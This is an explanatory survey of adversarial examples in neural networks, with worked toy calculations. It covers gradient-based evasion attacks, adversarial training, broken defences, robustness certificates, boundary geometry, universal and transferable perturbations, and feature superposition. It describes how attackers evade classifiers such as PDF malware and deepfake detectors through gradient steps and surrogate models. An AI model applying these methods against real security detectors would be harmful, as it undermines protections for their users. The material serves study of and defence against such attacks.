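# Adversarial vulnerability and the limits of certified robustness in neural networks

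## What is an adversarial example, and what does a robustness certificate promise?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a neural network's answer changes although the correct answer does not. In the best-known demonstrations, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network that had named the object correctly now labels it as something else, such as an ostrich. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists similar attacks on text, speech and video systems and on malware detectors.

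Researchers can test how well a network resists such changes by attacking it and counting how often it fails, or they can try to prove that no change below a certain size will alter its answer. Attacks take little compute and can be used on almost any network, but a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. A proof, called a certificate, rules out every successful attack below a given size, but only for one input. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, so the definitions start with them.

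### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier takes an input, written as a list of numbers, and returns a score for each class. For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, and the margin is that score minus the second-highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two scores tie, and the margin is zero there. To change the answer, an attacker has to move the input across this boundary.

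"Slightly" also has to be measured. L2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, and L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the input. The perturbation ball is the set of all points within a chosen radius of a given input, under the chosen distance. For an input of two numbers, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. For images, which may contain hundreds of thousands of numbers, a common choice is an L-infinity radius of about 0.031, or 8 steps on a 256-level brightness scale.

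A classifier small enough to work by hand shows how these pieces fit together. It has two classes, A and B, and two input numbers, and the score of A minus the score of B is

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5.

When this is positive, the answer is A. At the input (3, 1), it is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, so the answer is A with a margin of 8. The boundary is the line where the expression equals zero.

The score falls fastest when the input moves directly against the weights (3, 4), and each unit moved in that direction lowers it by √(3² + 4²) = 5. The L2 distance to the boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6. Under L-infinity distance, the attacker may change both numbers by the full allowance at once, and lowering both by one unit lowers the score by 3 + 4 = 7. The L-infinity distance is therefore 8/7, or about 1.14. At a radius of 1.2, the classifier is robust at this input under L2 distance but not under L-infinity distance,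 so a claim of robustness is incomplete unless it states both the distance used and the radius.

### How an attack searches the ball

By 2004, spammers were evading simple linear filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Many researchers hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better, but *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first released in 2013) gave reason to doubt that. Its attack uses the gradient, a list of numbers measuring how fast the score changes as each input number changes. The attack repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score of the class the attacker wants to escape. If a step goes beyond the allowed distance, the attack moves the input back to the edge.

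In tests on detectors that flag malicious PDF files by counting keywords, the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them tends to break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. An attacker without access to the detector's internals did nearly as well by training a substitute model on 100 files that the detector had labelled.

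Neural networks appeared much more robust in the same test, but only because the search stalled at the start. Their score was almost flat far from the boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards regions full of harmless files, the search progressed and the networks failed too. Researchers later rediscovered several times that a stalled search can make a network look robust.

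Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same fragility independently in deep image classifiers, and gave adversarial examples their name. They searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and every image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. Random noise was far less damaging. Noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits barely readable still left a classifier right about half the time, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. (Why boundaries lie so close in some directions is the next section's subject.)

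Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Their method computes the gradient of the loss (the training penalty for a wrong answer) and moves every input number by the full radius in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst L-infinity change for a linear classifier, for the reason given in the 8/7 calculation, but it may not be the worst for a curved function.

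Projected gradient descent, now the standard attack, takes many smaller steps instead. Here is a run on the toy classifier with an L-infinity radius of 1.2 and steps of 0.5:

| Step | Input | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | (3, 1) | 8 |
| 1 | (2.5, 0.5) | 4.5 |
| 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 3, before projection | (1.5, −0.5) | −2.5 |
| 3, after projection | (1.8, −0.2) | −0.4 |

The third step lands outside the ball, and the projection brings it back to a change of 1.2 in each number. The score is still negative, so the classifier now answers B. With a radius of 1, the search would have stopped at (2, 0) with a score of 1, and because the classifier is linear, we would know that no point in the ball has a lower score. We wouldn't know this for a deep network, because the search may have stopped at a local minimum while another point in the ball has a much lower score. Attackers therefore repeat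 the search from many random starting points.

This description assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attacks, even where real attackers would know less, because they want to measure the worst case.

### Training against attacks, and why so many defences failed

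The natural remedy is to train the network on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on handwritten digits, and the error rate on such attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in the form it has kept since. Write θ for the network's parameters, x for a training input, y for its correct label, δ for a change within the ball and L for the loss. The aim is to

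minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of the maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y).

In practice, training alternates between the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimization, which is the trainer's. Projected gradient descent first finds a perturbation δ that raises the loss on each input, and the trainer then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs.

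If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough final loss would prove that no allowed change defeats the network on those inputs. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points in the ball around individual inputs, and the losses it reached were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not do much better, but accepted that isolated, much worse points could exist where gradient methods do not find them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Reducing that bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss also falls.

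Adversarial training has nonetheless held up better than rival defenses, many of which disrupted the attack's search without moving the boundary. For example, suppose the toy classifier outputs only +1 for A and −1 for B instead of the score. The gradient is now zero wherever it exists, so projected gradient descent can't move the input, and the classifier appears perfectly robust even though the boundary is still 1.6 away.

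Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Some put a step with no usable gradient in front of the network, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attackers can work around each of these methods. For example, if a defence first passes the image through a filter whose output closely resembles its input, the attacker can run the filter as normal but compute the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work.

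These attacks defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one in part. Four of them, when used alone, fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defenses that did not rely on bad gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, which was about the figure originally reported.

The problem persisted after 2018. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Breaking a defence no longer always requires an expert. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a group of AI agents built on the models of the time defeated 37% of a collection of real research defences unaided. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) still describe robustness to small bounded changes as "largely unsolved"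 and complain that many evaluations lack rigour.

Careless testing explains part of this record, but even a careful defender has to rule out every possible attack, because an attacker needs only one that works. Empirical robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still gets right under the best known attacks, can only fall as attacks improve.

### What a certificate proves

Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe the task as a search for the smallest margin over all inputs in a ball around the original input. For each rival class, the margin is the correct class's score minus the rival's. If the smallest margin is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball changes the answer.

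An attack computes the margin at some point it has found. The true minimum may be lower, so attacks tend to overstate robustness. A verifier (a program that looks for certificates) usually computes a number that is provably no higher than the minimum, so it tends to understate robustness. If that number is positive, no attack limited to the allowed perturbations can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

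One way to get such a number uses the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. For the toy classifier's score, it is 5 under L2 distance and 7 under L-infinity distance. If the margin is 8, an L2 change smaller than 8/5, or 1.6, cannot change the answer, because the score moves by at most 5 times the size of the input change. Here 1.6 is also the exact distance to the boundary. If we could show only that the L2 constant is at most 10, the certified radius would drop to 0.8, which is still valid but only half the true distance.

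Szegedy and colleagues found a much worse case of this in 2013, when they bounded the Lipschitz constants of eight layers of AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, at between 2.75 and 11. Multiplying the bounds for successive layers gives a combined bound of roughly 790,000. With a margin of 8, that would certify a radius of about a hundred-thousandth. They noted that a small enough bound would guarantee that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that any exist.

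A verifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input as robust, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every robust input robust. The verifier that uses only the bound of 10 is sound but not complete. It returns "unknown" for the input (3, 1) at an L2 radius of 1, although the input is robust out to 1.6. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (2022)*, a survey from a formal verification perspective, describes completeness as the absence of false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation and is usually infeasible for large networks. Some methods also relax soundness slightly, accepting a small, fixed chance (0.1%, say) of certifying an input that is not robust.

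Brau and colleagues stress that certifiability and robustness are logically independent. The toy classifier is as certifiable as a model can be, because an exact formula gives its distance to the boundary at every input. Yet at the input (1, 0.6) the score is only 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.08, so the classifier is only slightly robust there. Conversely, heavy training may make a network very hard to fool while leaving no practical way to prove it. How often that happens depends on the verifier as well as the network. Li and colleagues report that complete verifiers can certify high robustness for small networks with strong empirical defences, where most incomplete verifiers cannot.

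A certificate proves that a classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If (3, 1) belonged to class B, the toy classifier would be wrong there, and the certificate would guarantee that it keeps giving that wrong answer everywhere within 1.6 units. A certificate also applies only to its own input, distance measure and radius. For example, an L-infinity certificate at radius 0.031 does not guarantee the same answer when the image is rotated.

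For this reason the usual summary figure is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that are certified at a stated radius. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 test inputs right, and the best known attacks change its answer on 18 of those. Its empirical robust accuracy is 62%. A sound verifier certifies 60 of the 100 inputs at the same radius, but the network is wrong on 5 of them, so certified accuracy is 55%. The true robust accuracy is between 55% and 62%. A better attack might break the seven inputs that make up the difference, or a tighter proof might show that they are safe.

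## Why do decision boundaries lie so close to ordinary inputs?

Deliberate changes to an image do far more damage than random noise, so the decision boundary must be close to the image in some directions and much further away in most others. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this can happen even with a linear classifier, if the input has enough dimensions.

### Small changes that add up

The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Take a linear classifier whose weights are all +0.01 or −0.01, and let an attacker change each number by the usual 8/255. Changing one number moves the score by only 0.0003. But if the attacker chooses the sign of each change to suit the sign of its weight, every change pushes the score the same way, and the total is

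3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical total is then

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

Random changes of this size would practically never alter the class of an image with a score of 0.5, but a deliberate attack would do so easily. The effect of a deliberate change grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the effect of a random change grows only with the square root of that number, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the attacker's advantage.

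Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction. They argued that deep networks fail for the same reason, because designers use nearly linear parts to make training easier. When they moved a digit steadily along the attack direction, a network's scores changed in straight-line segments and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. This was evidence against an older idea, described in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), that adversarial examples are rare pockets scattered among normal inputs like the rational numbers among the reals.

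Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the linear account "generally accepted" but disputed it. They proposed that adversarial vulnerability comes from the angle at which the boundary meets the data, and that overfitting causes this angle.

The arithmetic explains how an attacker can overturn a score of 0.5, but not why the score is only 0.5. The same attack would fail against a score of 20. As *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes, a small change is enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector, which is about 0.55 in this example. But dividing the score by that length gives the L2 distance to the boundary (0.9 here), so this condition only restates that the input is close to the boundary.

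Real networks are also not linear, even over short distances. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear only within each region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions, and that the attack direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear account. The finding rules out exact linearity, but a score can still rise steadily across many regions if its slope changes little from one to the next.

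### How a boundary bends

If an arrow slides along a decision boundary while staying at right angles to it, the arrow keeps pointing the same way on a flat boundary, such as a linear classifier's, and tips on a curved one. The shape operator takes a direction of travel along the boundary and returns how fast, and which way, the arrow tips. In some directions the arrow tips only forwards or backwards, not sideways, and the rates of tipping in those directions are the principal curvatures. On a sphere of radius 2, every principal curvature is 1/2 (up to sign). A boundary point in the space of CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures. A curvature counts as positive where the boundary bends towards the input and negative where it bends away.

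Curvature affects how many short routes to the boundary an attacker has. Suppose the attacker takes the shortest route first, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, with each new route at right angles to all the earlier ones. If there are two classes and the boundary is flat, there is only one route, because every direction at right angles to it runs parallel to the boundary. With ten classes and flat boundaries, there are at most nine routes, because ten class scores have only nine independent differences.

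In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) built on earlier measurements suggesting that decision boundaries are nearly flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. When they moved images along the most curved directions, the class scores changed sharply. For example, an image of a deer was classified as a frog after faint diamond stripes were added. Moving images along flat directions had little effect. The networks also relied on the curved directions to classify ordinary images, so suppressing those directions to gain robustness reduced accuracy. The curvature estimates were fairly rough because they averaged the second derivatives of the scores over many images.

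### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, ran the search for successive routes on ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70. They tested two versions of each network, one trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and one trained adversarially, on 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class. For each image they found the smallest L2 change that altered the answer, then the smallest at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50. They also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions in the space these changes span.

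The search found all 50 directions for every image. Distances grew slowly and smoothly, mostly over the first few directions. For the ordinarily trained network, even the fiftieth change was hard to see. The table gives the accuracy that remained after moving images along only the first direction or only the tenth.

| L2 radius | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
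| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

A change of 0.5, spread evenly over 3,072 numbers, alters each by only about 0.009, or roughly two steps on a 256-level brightness scale. Yet a change of that size along the tenth direction alone made the ordinarily trained network misclassify every image. The adversarially trained network had far fewer directions in which such a small change caused errors. At the same radius, its accuracy was 65.4% along the first direction but rose to 84.5% along the second.

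If the boundaries were flat, an exact search would have found at most nine routes, apart from complications such as the limits on pixel values. So unless the search was very imprecise, curvature probably accounts for many of the other 41.

Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature directly for 50 of the images, using ten directions for each. They used versions of the networks with smooth activation functions, because computing the shape operator requires second derivatives. Every boundary point they examined curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and in ordinarily trained networks the average curvature near an image tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, most noticeably in the directions the search had found. Both distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on architecture or test accuracy.

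Flatness alone does not protect a network. The linear classifier with 3,072 inputs has a perfectly flat boundary and is still easy to fool.

They also checked their curvature formula on spheres, whose curvature is known, and it was accurate to within rounding error. Two formulas from earlier work gave wrong answers. One was off by exactly the amount that a single extra zero among the curvatures would cause, which is fairly harmless. The other was off by about 150 on average for a ten-dimensional sphere whose curvature is 1. It may still have worked in the cases it was originally used for, but those older curvature figures need checking.

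The results support Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than isolated pockets. They are also evidence against a 2019 proposal that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. However, the figure of 50 directions may be specific to CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, the same search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images.

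The search is greedy. It fixes each direction before looking for the next, so each choice restricts all the later ones. Like any attack, it can overestimate the distance to the boundary but not underestimate it. We can therefore be confident that ordinarily trained networks have nearby boundaries in many directions. The evidence that adversarial training moved those boundaries away is weaker, because it depends on the search having worked about as well on the adversarially trained networks. The search also provides no information about the other 3,022 perpendicular directions. The distances along random directions need careful interpretation too, because they exclude every case where the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range. For the ordinarily trained network, this removed up to 60% of the directions.

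### How much boundary is nearby

Another approach is to measure how much boundary a region contains, rather than how near the closest part is. The volume of a thin layer around a surface is roughly the layer's thickness times the surface's area. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used this to estimate the size of the boundary, which they call its volume. They sampled 100,000 random points in a region and used a one-step attack to count how many lay within a very small distance of the boundary. The attack can miss a nearby boundary, so the count tends to be too low.

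Researchers trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image sets while varying dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. In convolutional networks, the standard design for images, the part of the decision boundary near the training images was smallest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks followed no single pattern. On one dataset, the boundary near the training images kept shrinking as dropout increased, even after accuracy had peaked.

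These experiments tested accuracy on new images, not robustness. They also sampled points fairly far from the training images. For the convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a typical point was about 1.6 away in L2 distance, whereas Paiton and colleagues found boundaries within 0.5 of every image in at least ten directions. A network could have little boundary in the wider region around an image and still have some very close to it.

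### Dimples in the boundary

These measurements show where the boundary is but not how training puts it there. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) observe that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. This surface is like a sheet of paper floating in a room, with cat pictures and guacamole pictures scattered across it. A boundary made of vertical walls between the groups would stay well away from most pictures. Shamir and colleagues argue that training instead brings the boundary down to lie along the sheet, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that it passes just below each cat and just above each guacamole.

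Training can do this because it scores the network only on pictures in the sheet, so the network can use the space above and below. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, but then an attacker needs to move a picture only a short way up or down. Moving down has nothing to do with what guacamole looks like, so the change resembles noise.

In two- and three-dimensional simulations, the boundary first moved close to the data and then formed dimples. The evidence from real images is less clear. The average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary fell during the first few rounds of training and then levelled off, as the model predicts, but it was already small before training began.

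Shamir and colleagues also approximated the image surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (128 for CIFAR-10) and then reconstructs it. Compared with unrestricted attacks, attacks that had to stay on this surface needed changes 6.2 times as large, while attacks that had to leave it needed changes only 1% larger.

Most of this effect follows from the number of dimensions, so it is weaker support than it looks. The surface has 128 dimensions out of 3,072. If the score changed fastest in a random direction, an attack confined to the surface would need changes about √(3,072/128) ≈ 4.9 times as large as an unrestricted attack, so the excess on CIFAR-10 is modest. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the measured factor was 5.7, compared with 6.5 expected by chance. For handwritten digits, it was 3.6, compared with 7. The score was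 more sensitive to directions off the surface than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10.

The measurements by Paiton and colleagues fit the idea that the boundary stays close to images over a wide area. They fit less well with the model of Shamir and colleagues, in which adversarial training deepens the dimples and makes the boundary turn more sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that it makes the boundary flatter. This may be because they measured near the floor of each dimple, which could be flat even if the sides are steep. But that explanation works less well for the lines between pairs of test images, where they also found flatter boundaries.

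### Why training may settle on a fragile network

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) replaces pictures of this kind with a proof, but for much simpler networks, with two layers of weights and ReLU units. Each training example is a vector of d numbers with Euclidean length √d, and any two are nearly at right angles, so they are far apart.

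A robust network is easy to construct for such data by giving each example its own unit, with weights that make the unit respond only to that example. An attacker must then change the input by an amount proportional to √d, which is comparable to the distance between examples.

Many networks classify the data correctly, and gradient training tends towards one with small weights. More exactly, it converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Vardi and colleagues proved that every such network is fragile. The sum of one class's examples minus the sum of the other's, scaled down, is a perturbation that flips the network's answer on any training example when it is either added or subtracted.

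With m examples split fairly evenly between the classes, the attacker needs a change of at most a constant times √(d/m). If m grows in proportion to d, which requires the examples to be very nearly perpendicular, this limit stays the same as d grows, while the robust network's tolerance increases.

The mechanism resembles the linear account. Training builds each unit's weights from many examples, so a step in the combined direction of those examples adds up many small effects. The result is still surprising, because in a linear classifier the smallest weights that achieve a given margin also put the boundary as far as possible from the training examples.

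The main theorem requires fewer training examples than there are numbers in each input. CIFAR-10 far exceeds this limit, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. In experiments with datasets above the limit, the same change still flipped the classification of almost every example. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit by assuming that the data form well-separated clusters. Its result also covers new inputs, which the trained network classifies accurately but not robustly, even though a robust network exists. Both proofs apply only to two-layer networks.

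The proofs hold for any number of units in the network, which is consistent with Paiton and colleagues' finding that architecture matters less than training. But the proofs guarantee only one short path from each input to the decision boundary, not fifty. They also construct that path from a mixture of training examples, whereas Shamir and colleagues expect it to point away from the surface the examples lie on. Both could be true of real images, because a blend of thousands of photographs rarely looks like a photograph.

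## Why does one perturbation fool many inputs and many models?

The perturbation in Vardi and colleagues' proof is the same for every training example, apart from its sign. Similarly, a single pattern of faint noise can change a large image classifier's answer on most photographs, and the pattern often works on classifiers with different designs.

### One perturbation for most photographs

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns for six image classifiers. For each network they used 10,000 ImageNet training images and allowed a change of at most 10 steps on the 256-level brightness scale. They then added the finished pattern to 50,000 images that had played no part in the search, and between 78% and 94% of the answers changed. For one network, a pattern built from only 500 images still changed more than 30% of the answers,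 although ImageNet has 1,000 classes and most of them had at most one image in the search. (These figures count changed answers, so they include some images that the network had got wrong to begin with.)

The networks assigned most of the perturbed images to a few "dominant" classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the input space, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere. After the team retrained one network on perturbed images, a new perturbation still changed 76% of its answers, down from 94%, and further rounds of retraining brought no improvement. Each network has many universal perturbations, and five that the team made for the same network were nearly at right angles to one another, so learning to resist a few leaves many others. Researchers have since extended the idea to networks that locate objects or label every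 pixel, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026).

### Boundaries that face the same way

Random noise is far less effective than a universal perturbation of the same L2 length. When both had a length of 2,000, compared with about 50,000 for a typical image, the universal perturbation changed 85% of one network's answers and the noise changed 10%. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, no single vector could do much better than noise, so their directions must be related.

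Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by comparing the normals to the decision boundary, the directions perpendicular to it, near many images. The shortest path from an image to the boundary meets it at right angles, so it gives the normal at that point. They scaled each normal to length 1 and made the normals the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the normals align with each of a series of perpendicular directions, from the most shared to the least. Directions chosen at random give values that fall slowly. A linear classifier with two classes gives a single non-zero value, because all its normals are parallel. For the deep network the values fell quickly, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

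They then drew a random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 of these directions and scaled it to length 2,000. Adding it to new images changed 38% of the answers, almost four times as many as ordinary noise did.

A random vector from the subspace fools more images than random noise does because more of its length typically lies along the normal to the decision boundary. A random unit vector in 100 dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√100 = 0.1 along any given direction in that space. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so for noise the typical component is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. Scaled up to a length of 2,000, the subspace vector moves an image about 200 units along the normal, and the noise moves it about 5. The published figures imply that a typical image is about 50 units from the boundary, so noise usually falls well short. The subspace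 vector goes far enough most of the time, but in about half of all cases it points away from the boundary. For a flat boundary, this gives a success rate of about 40%. The close match with the measured 38% is probably partly luck, since the normals don't lie exactly in the subspace and images differ in their distance from the boundary.

*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) turned this reasoning into a theorem. The theorem assumes that the boundaries are flat near the images, that every image is one unit from its boundary, and that the normals lie near a subspace of m dimensions. Under these assumptions, there is a vector with length on the order of √m such that, for most images, either adding or subtracting it changes the answer. Random noise needs a length on the order of √d, where d is the number of values in the image.

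The theorem doesn't explain why universal perturbations can be so short or why they fool so many images. In deep networks, m is large enough that the guaranteed length far exceeds the lengths that work in practice. With two equally common classes and a flat boundary, adding one vector to every image can fool the network on at most half of them, because a vector that moves one class toward the boundary moves the other away, yet universal perturbations fool far more.

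Curvature in the decision boundary helps explain why one perturbation fools many inputs. If the boundary bends towards an image on either side, a step in either direction can cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 images and a small network to look for directions in which the boundary bends towards many images at once. Random vectors drawn from those directions changed the network's answers on nearly 85% of new images. Their earlier search method achieved about the same rate but needed at least 2,000 images. Early curvature estimates were rough, but the 85% figure doesn't depend on them because it is a direct count of changed answers.

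### From one network to another

The universal perturbations of 2016 also fooled networks they weren't made for. The one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the answers on each of the other five networks, while the one made for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%. This may be because networks with different designs can share some of their strongly curved directions, as two did in the 2017 measurements.

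An adversarial example transfers when an attacker makes it against one model, the surrogate, and it also fools another, the target. Biggio and colleagues relied on transfer when they attacked a PDF detector through a surrogate. Transfer matters for security because the attacker needs no access to the target.

Transfer between models is also unreliable. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred published methods under equal conditions, with an L-infinity radius of 16/255. A basic attack on ResNet-50 fooled that network on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5% and a vision transformer, which has a very different design, on 7.5%. Later methods do much better, and one fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of images and the transformer on 46.3%. Some published methods failed to beat older ones once the conditions were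 equal.

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of faked images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, so they could compare pairs that differed in only one respect. The table shows the average rise in the attack's success, in percentage points, when the surrogate and target share a property. AutoAttack is a standard suite of attacks, and the second attack is designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise.

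| Shared property | AutoAttack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |

Averaged over all surrogates, transfer succeeded 7% of the time for AutoAttack and 20% for the second attack. Different surrogates fooled the target on different images, so when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as fooled if any eligible surrogate's version of it worked, the figure rose to 64%, even though they had excluded every surrogate with the target's design or its full set of training fakes. An attacker couldn't count on reaching 64% without knowing which version to send, but the low average is still a poor measure of the target's robustness. The researchers trained each detector only once, so some of the differences may reflect chance in training.

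### Useful patterns that people don't see

If attacks transfer because models share training data, the weakness may come partly from the data. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern in the input a non-robust feature if it does help predict the class but a small perturbation can reverse it. For example, it could be a faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats. Ordinary training does not favor ears and whiskers over such a texture.

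The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used deliberately wrong labels. The researchers perturbed ordinary images slightly so that a trained network assigned each one to another class, then relabelled each image with that class. To a person, the new collection looked mislabelled, with photographs of dogs marked "cat". Yet a fresh network trained only on this collection classified ordinary, correctly labelled images well. The visible content of the training images couldn't have taught it to do this, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also correlate with the correct classes in ordinary photographs.

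"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes a version of the training data that kept mainly the robust features. Ordinary training on it produced robust networks. The paper's explanation for transfer between models is that networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same fragile patterns.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how real non-robust features are. It compared four ways of training a network, including self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. Robust features remained useful in all four, but the non-robust features, which came from attacks on ordinary networks trained with labels, became largely useless to the self-supervised methods. The paper concludes that they are shortcuts specific to one style of training. This hardly affects the explanation of transfer between ordinary classifiers, which all train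 in that style, but it is evidence against treating non-robust features as properties of the data alone. The paper also found that training only on robust features did not make networks robust under every method, so there must be another source of weakness.

### More concepts than dimensions

One possible explanation is the way networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 numbers can hold 512 concepts along perpendicular directions without any of them affecting the others. Networks often have to represent more concepts than that, and they can do so by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which is called superposition. This works as long as few concepts are active at once, but each active concept slightly activates others, which is called interference.

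A made-up example shows how an attacker can use this. A network receives one number for each of four classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest number. The network has only two internal dimensions, so it places A to the right, B up, C to the left and D down. A's score is then A's number minus C's, and B's score is B's number minus D's. C's score is the negative of A's, and D's is the negative of B's. If most of the numbers are close to zero, these scores usually pick the right class. The attacker now changes each number by 0.06.

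| Class | Input before | Score before | Input after | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.16 | −0.38 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.42 |

A still has the largest input, so the correct answer hasn't changed, but the network now answers B. Half of the effect came from C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. With four internal dimensions, the scores could equal the inputs, and no attack could change the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

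Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on networks of this kind. Let E be the matrix that compresses the input x into the internal representation Ex, and let w_c be the vector for class c, so that the score of class c is w_c · Ex. A perturbation δ raises the score of class k relative to class j by

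(w_k − w_j) · Eδ.

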